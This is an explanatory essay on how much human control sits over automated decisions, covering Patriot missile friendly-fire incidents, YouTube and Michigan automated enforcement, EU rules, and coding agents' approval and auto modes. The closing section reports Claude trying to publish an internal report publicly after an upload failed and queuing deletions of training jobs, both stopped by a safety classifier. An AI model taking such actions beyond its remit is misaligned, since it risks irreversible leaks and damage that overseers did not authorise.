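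In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley says the war left the Army with unwarranted trust in automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March 2003, local time. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

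The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was coming directly towards them. The battery queried the object electronically and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched in self-defence. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

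The computer mislabeled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile partly because its criteria were so broad. They covered such missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which responds automatically to electronic queries, should have prevented the error. Ground staff had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the flight, but the British board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that wasn't displayed in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew didn't know about the fault, so they had no reason to use it.

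Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The British board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have made little difference to this aircraft, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The lack of an IFF reply was weak confirmation of the label, because the computer had already counted it as one sign of a hostile missile. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification altogether. An operator who checked IFF again would have got the same result from the same faulty equipment. To catch the error, the crew needed information that the label didn't depend on.

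The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The British board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired automatically.

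In the British account, the system operated by consent, since the crew decided whether to engage and then launched the missile. But Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's use of automatic mode, and writes that a change made after the Tornado incident allowed the system to "remain" in that mode. If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew had about a minute to veto the engagement.

If the Patriot battery was in semi-automatic mode, the crew had to consent to firing, but in practice this worked much like a veto. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence at an object the system had labelled a threat. They were expected to approve the launch unless something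 gave them a reason to doubt the label.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves as a contributory factor.

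### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. Hawley reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. No missile could then launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added a consent step to a veto design, but the consent applied to the launchers, not to a particular target.

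On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, heading back to their aircraft carrier. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or didn't remember. The first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile, and the missile homed in on one of the F/A-18s.

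The director had decided to prepare to fire, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, his order also removed the last barrier to firing. If the system had required his consent for each target, he could have readied the launchers and still refused to attack that track.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a Central Command summary that gives a different sequence of events. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also mistook the jet for a missile. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

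The two versions may refer to the same order, since Hawley says the director's words were tantamount to an order to engage. They are harder to reconcile on what the radars detected, which was a false track in one version and a real aircraft that the operators misidentified in the other. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS account of Patriot operators seeing "spurious targets" labelled as incoming ballistic missiles, which shows that false tracks occurred in the war. If interference also caused this one, it might have affected both batteries, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it seemed.

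The accounts also differ on blame. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and it recommended a reprimand because he hadn't. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. According to The Washington Post, Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. The right to abort gave the board a reason to hold one officer responsible for the failure, even though that right had not saved the pilot.

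| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the radar detected | The aircraft | A false track in one account, the aircraft in the other |
| Label | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Mode | Not stated in the British summary | Automatic |
| Human action before launch | The crew launched | The command centre ordered launchers to ready, or ordered a launch |
| Time to decide | About one minute | No figure in either account |
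| Level of autonomy | Probably consent that worked like veto | Veto, behind a consent step for the launchers |

### Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its classified report on Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or loss of life. The board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy system.

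The task force found three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The various air defence systems didn't share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriots engaged.

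With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate can make the label "missile" unreliable. The figures in the table are calculated by assuming that the system correctly labels the nine real missiles and mislabels some friendly flights.

| Friendly flights labelled as missiles | False missile labels | Share of all missile labels that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 31% |
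| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |

The last row matches the number of aircraft shot down, but it counts only errors that led to a shootdown, and the F/A-18 itself may not have been mislabelled. A system can therefore be right about 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft and still be wrong about most of the things it calls missiles. Operators who saw the Patriot track thousands of aircraft correctly could easily have come to trust it too much.

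In a heavy attack, the same error rate would matter much less. With 500 incoming missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mislabel one friendly flight as a missile, so only one of 501 missile labels would be false. Crews would then have good reason to fire quickly, as they had been trained to do.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, repairing Mode 4, and improving the shared picture of the airspace. These measures depend on one another. Requiring one more approval before the Patriot crew fired on the Tornado would probably have achieved little when their only evidence was a symbol on a screen and a missing identification reply.

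### Monitoring and training

After the shootdowns, an Army general described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could become vigilant at the right time. Hawley replied, in effect, that they mostly couldn't. He argues that people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods when nothing unusual happens, and that when something does happen, they need time to understand the situation before they can intervene sensibly.

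The shootdowns support the second part of this argument better than the first. In both cases, the operators saw the track and responded to it, but accepted the wrong interpretation. An alarm to regain their attention would not have helped much, but better knowledge of the surrounding airspace might have.

Hawley also blames training. After the 1991 war, the Army reduced the training of Patriot crews and the experience required of them, though operators of an automated system often need to understand it in greater depth. The training relied heavily on rote drills, so crews learned to carry out procedures correctly but had little practice at deciding when the system might be wrong. In his view, a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the crew can intervene.

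The rules did little to prevent this. For about 20 years, such systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Hawley says developers and commanders claimed to meet it even when they had little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

By 2017, the Army had added oversight of engagement decisions and included incidents like the shootdowns in its training. Trainees learned how to query the system about its labels. But training wasn't much longer, and operators still moved to other posts before becoming fully proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events didn't follow the test script.

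Hawley writes as someone whose warnings the Army had ignored, and he relies partly on his own recollections. He acknowledges that human factors researchers can predict the kinds of errors that will occur much better than their number or timing. Two shootdowns also can't show how much each cause contributed, because poor training, weak communications and faulty identification were all present at once. But his diagnosis agrees with the main findings of both official inquiries, and he anticipated the problem in his 1992 paper.

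### When there is no time for consent

Despite these criticisms, Hawley supports automatic engagement in some circumstances. He considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too brief for a person to control directly. A saturation attack, where many missiles arrive together, could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every engagement. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little could restrict it when it needs to act quickly.

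Suppose 12 missiles come into range and the battery has one minute to engage them. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each engagement, the battery can engage only six. If the operator has a veto instead, the system can engage all 12 while the operator spends the minute on the one or two tracks that look doubtful. This works only if the display shows which tracks are doubtful and the operator can stop one engagement without stopping the rest. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all-or-none and gave operators few points at which to influence it.

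The Air Force's response to the second shootdown shows the drawback of requiring consent. It barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Hawley says that there was often too little time to get approval before engaging a ballistic missile, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No further Iraqi missiles arrived, so the consequences of the delay are unknown.

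One compromise is to allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles and require human consent for everything else. The F/A-18 case shows the weakness of this rule, because the batteries were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. If the machine mislabels an aircraft as a missile, it can fire on the aircraft without consent. Automatic fire is easier to justify when separate evidence, such as warning of a large attack or an area closed to friendly aircraft, makes a false label less likely or less dangerous.

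The time-pressure argument is weaker for the Tornado. Even one minute might have been enough to check with headquarters if the battery had had a working data link. But if the label had been right, waiting would have been dangerous because an anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the battery's crew. The MIT simulation of four armed drones treated a wrongful strike as equivalent to missing one ordinary target, but here either error could have killed people.

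### What weapons rules ask of the human

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, defined an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition even though people can stop it. Hawley calls it "near-autonomous" because he reserves "autonomous" for systems that people cannot stop.

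Under the directive, a weapon at the veto level is an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. This definition captures the purpose of a veto, but it doesn't specify how many seconds operators must have to intervene or what they must know. Both matter, since the tactical director was formally able to abort the missile that killed the F/A-18 pilot.

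As of March 2026, the policy had last been updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered a new update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed updating because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

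US targeting doctrine may be moving towards the veto level. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a doctrine revision that the US military approved in April 2026. The revision describes current practice as humans initiating actions and envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

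No treaty specifically regulates these weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules at the convention's review conference in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

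The conference settled on a two-year process. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Patriot's automatic mode is meant for incoming missiles, so it would probably be restricted rather than prohibited, unless states judged it too unpredictable.

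## YouTube removals and Michigan fraud findings without prior human confirmation

In 2020, YouTube let software remove more videos before any person had looked at them. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system accuse people of fraud without prior human review. Both were act-then-inform designs, but no operator was assigned to review the finished decisions. A person usually reviewed a case only if the uploader or claimant appealed. Michigan eventually checked the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70 per cent of them.

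### YouTube's choice to over-enforce

Most of YouTube's moderation normally works at the consent level, where software flags a suspicious video and a human reviewer decides whether it breaks the rules. In March 2020, as the pandemic emptied its offices, YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some content without human review.

YouTube explained its reasoning in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. It let the software remove more videos than the remaining reviewers could check, knowing that some would be harmless. Limiting removals to what reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy, and removals of content that the software suspected in those areas more than tripled.

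A strike is a heavier penalty than a removal because it counts against the whole channel. YouTube did not issue strikes for videos removed without human review unless it had very high confidence that they broke the rules. It could restore a wrongly removed video, but the uploader would have lost viewers in the meantime.

YouTube's transparency reports show what happened to removals and appeals. The 2019 counts come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*. The 2020 counts come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, with exact figures from MyJoyOnline and Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*. The last row comes from Google's *Transparency Report*. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

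| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated, as share of appeals | Reinstated, as share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5,887,021 | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 0.4% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11,401,696 | 325,439 | 161,000 | 49% | 1.4% |
| A later quarter, published by March 2025 | 9,456,987 | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% | 0.8% |

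The share of appeals that succeeded doubled in the first full quarter of the new arrangement, which suggests that a larger share of removals were mistakes. Yet the share of removals that uploaders appealed rose only slightly, from 2.7 to 2.9 per cent. One reason may be that uploaders had less to gain from appealing a removal that came without a strike against their channel.

The comparison between quarters is rough. Uploaders have 30 days to appeal, so an appeal or reinstatement can fall in a later quarter than the removal. In June 2020, Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* announced corrections to the appeal totals and to the reinstatements for late 2019. The jump in removals also looks smaller over a longer period, because YouTube had removed almost nine million videos in the second quarter of 2019, before the change.

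Appeals probably corrected only a small share of the wrongful removals. YouTube says its reviewers normally find that millions of flagged videos each quarter don't break its rules. Appeals restored 161,000 videos in the second quarter of 2020. The millions are not an estimate of wrongful removals, because the software may have removed only the videos it scored as most suspicious. But if it removed even a modest fraction of the videos reviewers would have cleared, uploaders would have had to appeal far more often to catch the mistakes reviewers would have caught.

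It's also unclear whether the change made removal faster. In late 2019, YouTube removed at least 58 per cent of the videos it took down before anyone had watched them (calculated from Android Central's figures). In the second quarter of 2020, the share was 42 per cent, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). But the number of videos removed before anyone had watched them rose from about 3.4 million to 4.8 million, and a different mix of videos could explain the lower share.

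By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Low (2020) reposted a Financial Times interview in which Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said human decisions "tend to be more nuanced" on hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. YouTube says in its current guidance that software may decide alone when its confidence is high, but that most flagged content goes to a trained reviewer before any action.

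### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, processed unemployment claims and checked them for signs of fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and handled cases dating back to 2007. In these cases, the computer both flagged suspected fraud and issued the finding, and the state then imposed penalties and collected money.

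People accused of fraud could appeal only if they knew about the accusation. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes two reports by the state auditor. In February 2016, the auditor found that appeals had upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings. In April, the auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time. The plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, alleged that the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many of them no longer used, and that the system treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. Someone who had last claimed benefits in 2007 would have had little reason to check such an account in 2014.

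The agency reviewed the findings in stages. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives exact counts for the first review, which covered some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an agency announcement, gives interim results for cases in which staff had taken some part. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from the Small Business Association of Michigan (SBAM), gives the final results.

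| Review | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer only | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| May 2017, staff involved | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Final, computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, staff involved | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final, all cases | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The final computer-only group was nearly twice as large as the group in the first review, for reasons not given in the published accounts. If it included all the earlier cases, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the added ones (our calculation). The error rate for computer-only findings was therefore very high by any count, but the 93 per cent figure applies only to the cases the agency checked first.

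The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015 but did not complete its review until August 2017, so a person wrongly accused in October 2013 who never appealed could have waited almost four years for a correction. In January 2017, a federal judge approved an agreement that halted collection until staff had reviewed each case and sent the claimant a new notice (Associated Press, 2017). The state set out to refund $20.8 million.

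A woman told Bridge Michigan that the state was still taking her money even after clearing her of fraud, and that it had intercepted her $614 tax refund in 2017. The state now requires staff to review every fraud accusation, which moves the system to the consent level.

### Did staff involvement halve the errors?

The agency reversed 85 per cent of the computer-only findings and 44 per cent of those with staff involvement. The two groups are not comparable enough for this difference to show that staff prevented about half of the errors.

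The agency did not assign cases to staff at random. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), another agency announcement, describes the staff group as computer-identified cases that later involved both agency staff and contact with the claimant. Claimants who answered a letter may have differed from those who never received one, and their answers gave staff evidence that the computer lacked.

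Appeals also changed the makeup of the groups. The final review covered people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). A claimant in contact with staff probably knew about the accusation and had a better chance to appeal. If many wrongly accused people did so, their cases dropped out of the staff group, and the remaining cases make the staff's findings look more accurate than they were.

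The selection of cases makes the staff look worse. The review covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so it left out every suspicion that staff had dismissed. Suppose the computer sent staff 100 suspicions, of which 85 were wrong. If staff confirmed all 15 correct ones and dismissed 73 of the wrong ones, 27 findings would remain, and 12 of those, or 44 per cent, would be wrong. The published figure is therefore compatible with staff who caught 86 per cent of the computer's errors, and equally compatible with staff who caught none but received a larger share of correct suspicions.

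In either case, nearly 10,000 wrong findings remained in place despite staff involvement. Averaging quarterly wage information may explain many of these errors, since the agency had done this in 72 per cent of the reversals in the interim results. Suppose someone is unemployed for the first eight weeks of a 13-week quarter and then earns $1,300 a week for the last five. Their $6,500 in earnings averages $500 a week over the quarter, so they appear to have earned $500 in every week that they claimed benefits.

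An investigator who checks the computer's arithmetic will find it correct. To catch the error, they need to ask the employer or the claimant which weeks the claimant worked. The Patriot crew had a similar problem with the missing identification reply.

### Errors that nobody appealed

In the laboratory experiments, the person with the veto was an operator who saw many decisions and was responsible for all of them. At YouTube and in Michigan, the affected person effectively had to start the review, though only the organisation could reverse the decision. One advantage of this arrangement is that claimants know which weeks they worked and uploaders know what their videos are about, so they can recognise errors that would be hard to see from inside the agency or company.

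People affected by a decision must learn of it, understand it and think an appeal is worth the trouble before they challenge it. They also complain mainly about decisions that hurt them. A person whose fraud goes undetected won't report it, and nobody appeals when the software misses a harmful video, although viewers may flag it.

Appealed decisions are therefore an unusual selection of the system's decisions, and judging the system by them can be misleading. For example, two hypothetical services each issue 10,000 adverse decisions and have appeal reviewers who never make mistakes. One sends clear notices and makes it easy to appeal, and the other sends notices that few people read.

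| | Clear notices | Poor notices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 3,000 |
| Wrongly affected people who appeal | 200 (40%) | 150 (5%) |
| Rightly affected people who appeal | 95 (1%) | 210 (3%) |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 68% | 42% |
| True error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Errors that stay in place | 300 | 2,850 |

The service with clear notices looks worse when judged by the share of successful appeals, although it makes one-sixth as many errors. If it sent poorer notices, it would receive fewer appeals and might appear to improve.

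The general relationship is simple. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, w the share of wrongly affected people who appeal, and r the share of rightly affected people who appeal. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the reversal rate is:

e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

This equals e only when w and r are the same, that is, when people with good and bad cases are equally likely to appeal. w should usually be higher, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to complain. The reversal rate then overstates the error rate, but the number of reversals still gives a minimum for the number of errors.

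At least 161,000 of YouTube's removals in the second quarter of 2020 were wrongful, or 1.4 per cent. If the success rate of appeals applied to every removal, the number would be about 5.6 million. The published data are not enough to determine where the real number lies between these figures, or to rule out a higher one.

Michigan is unusual because the state later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. Appeals had overturned 92 per cent of the findings that were challenged, and the review overturned 70 per cent of the rest. Open Minds describes the 92 per cent as the system's error rate, which happens to be roughly right because most findings were wrong whether or not anyone appealed. Still, about 44,000 wrong findings would have remained if the state had relied on appeals alone.

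Google's figures for its Maps service show a wider gap. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) states that from January to June 2025 the company reversed about 1.3 million decisions after complaints and upheld about 815,000, a reversal rate of 61 per cent. But when people checked a random sample of automated decisions, they judged only 12 per cent to be wrong. The sample included decisions to leave content online, so 12 per cent isn't the error rate for removals alone. Random checks can still find errors that nobody has reported.

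For its Shopping service, Google gives no such sample. It reports that sellers appealed fewer than 0.07 per cent of automated actions, that 71 per cent of the appeals it closed succeeded, and that it overturned fewer than 0.05 per cent of all actions. These figures reveal little about the more than 99.9 per cent of actions that nobody appealed, so they don't establish whether the system is almost perfect or mostly wrong.

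### Automated moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes large platforms publish far more about these decisions than YouTube did in 2020. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a common format, which cover July to December 2025. In those six months, eight social media platforms sent about 630 million explanations of individual moderation decisions to a public database.

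The database should show how often a machine decided alone, but the labels are unreliable. TikTok recorded most of its decisions as fully automated. X recorded nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Readers therefore often cannot tell from the records whether a person confirmed a removal.

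Most platforms also reported nearly perfect accuracy. Facebook's figure was 100 per cent after rounding, but its recall, the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches, was only 52 per cent. Accuracy can be high despite low recall because most posts are harmless. Suppose one million posts include 1,000 that break the rules. A system that misses 480 of these and wrongly removes 22 harmless posts makes only 502 errors in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95 per cent even though it misses almost half of the rule-breaking posts.

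YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 per cent for videos and other user content, which would mean its software missed nearly all violations. But Google says automated systems detect the overwhelming majority of rule-breaking content. YouTube may have counted only the violations that software handled without a human reviewer. Trujillo and colleagues found many other inconsistencies, so platforms should be compared with caution.

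The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that platforms had reversed 30 per cent of them. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates that in the second half of 2025 platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. He calls this rate the closest thing the DSA offers to "a self-graded error rate".

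His own figures show why that reading is risky. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6 per cent of complaints and the retailer SHEIN in 93.5 per cent, but the platforms define complaints differently and attract different kinds, so the gap doesn't mean that SHEIN's decisions were ten times as likely to be wrong. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for repeatedly making unfounded complaints, which suggests that many of its appeals came from people with weak cases. In the first half of 2025, under the older reporting format, Google reversed its decision in 56 per cent of the YouTube complaints that led it to either reverse or uphold one. Most of those reversals concerned restrictions on advertising income. A change in what counts as a complaint could move the rate from 56 to 9.6 per cent without any change in the software.

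### When European law requires a person

European law doesn't set one level of autonomy for all automated decisions. Three provisions place the human at different points.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In principle, this requires human involvement before such a decision takes effect, which resembles the consent level. But the article allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit agreement. In the contract and agreement cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The exceptions therefore allow an act-then-inform design with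 review on request.

Article 22 can still apply to a decision that a human has signed. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an official who routinely accepts a computer's fraud label may add little protection.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Like the American rules for supervised autonomous weapons, Article 14 requires that people have a usable way to intervene but generally not that they approve each decision, so a system at the veto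 level can comply.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which makes this the consent level with two reviewers. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

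These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as biometrics and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Under the DSA, a platform may remove a post automatically, but Article 20(6) requires it to decide any complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The wording leaves some doubt about how closely a person has to examine each complaint, since supervising a process can mean less than deciding every case.

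This protection depends on people knowing they can complain. Article 17 of the DSA therefore requires platforms to explain each restriction, including whether they used automated means and how the user can challenge it, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets out. The same paper describes Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions. Proper notice of this kind would have helped many people in Michigan who missed the appeal deadline. It would not have helped those who received a notice but did nothing, and Article 20(6) of the DSA does not require a platform to review a decision that nobody contests.

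## Software agents that act without asking for approval

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software. It reads and edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. The researchers set the level of autonomy in the drone missions, but the user of a coding agent usually chooses it. The user can either approve each command or let the agent proceed and then interrupt it or undo its work.

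Experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, let it act without approval about twice as often as new users do. Skipping approval may remove less protection than one would expect, because testers asked to approve each command missed most of the dangerous ones. But protection then depends more on people reviewing the finished code, and at one software company, code got less review as output doubled.

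### Approving, interrupting and undoing

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, originally set Claude Code to ask before each action. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would default to auto mode, which does not ask before each action. In auto mode, a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent tries another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

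| Arrangement | Level | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each command | Consent | The agent waits |
| Approve a plan, then let the agent carry it out | Consent for the plan, act-then-inform for the steps | The agent waits before starting, but not afterwards |
| Approve everything automatically | Act-then-inform | Every command runs at once |
| Auto mode | Act-then-inform, with a software check | Most commands run at once |
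| Show each command with a countdown | Timed veto | The command runs when the countdown ends |

Users can interrupt Claude Code while it works. This resembles a timed veto, but Anthropic doesn't describe a countdown, so users aren't guaranteed time to object. A user who notices a misunderstanding in the agent's first file edits can stop it before it deletes a folder, but has no warning if the deletion comes first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, which operate websites for their users, gave them no way to step in during a task.

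A user's settings can also turn an agent that asks for consent into one that acts first and informs the user afterwards, even if it is still labelled as requiring consent. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed the agent to run any program in Python or a similar language, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

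### What a user can undo

Programmers normally keep their files under version control, which stores earlier versions. If an agent makes a bad edit, the user can restore the old file, so correcting it late does little harm. But version control can restore only what it has stored, so a command that resets the files can erase work the user hadn't yet saved as a version. Restoring a file also doesn't undo what the program did while the bad edit was in place, such as charging customers the wrong price.

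Deleted data can be recovered only from a backup, and nobody can reliably take back a message that someone has read or a secret that someone has copied. Anthropic describes two incidents among its own staff. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, Claude queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped both. Staff could have restarted the training jobs, at a cost, but if the report had been published, taking it down would not have recalled any copies.

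The type of command often doesn't show whether its effects can be undone. Uploading code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private but may disclose trade secrets if it is public, and a user who approves all such uploads in advance has approved both kinds.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic often couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones.

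### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The same study examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. It covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, when the default was still to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

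Anthropic interprets the two increases together as a sign that experienced users change strategy, watching for trouble instead of approving every step. The increases could instead reflect growing complacency.

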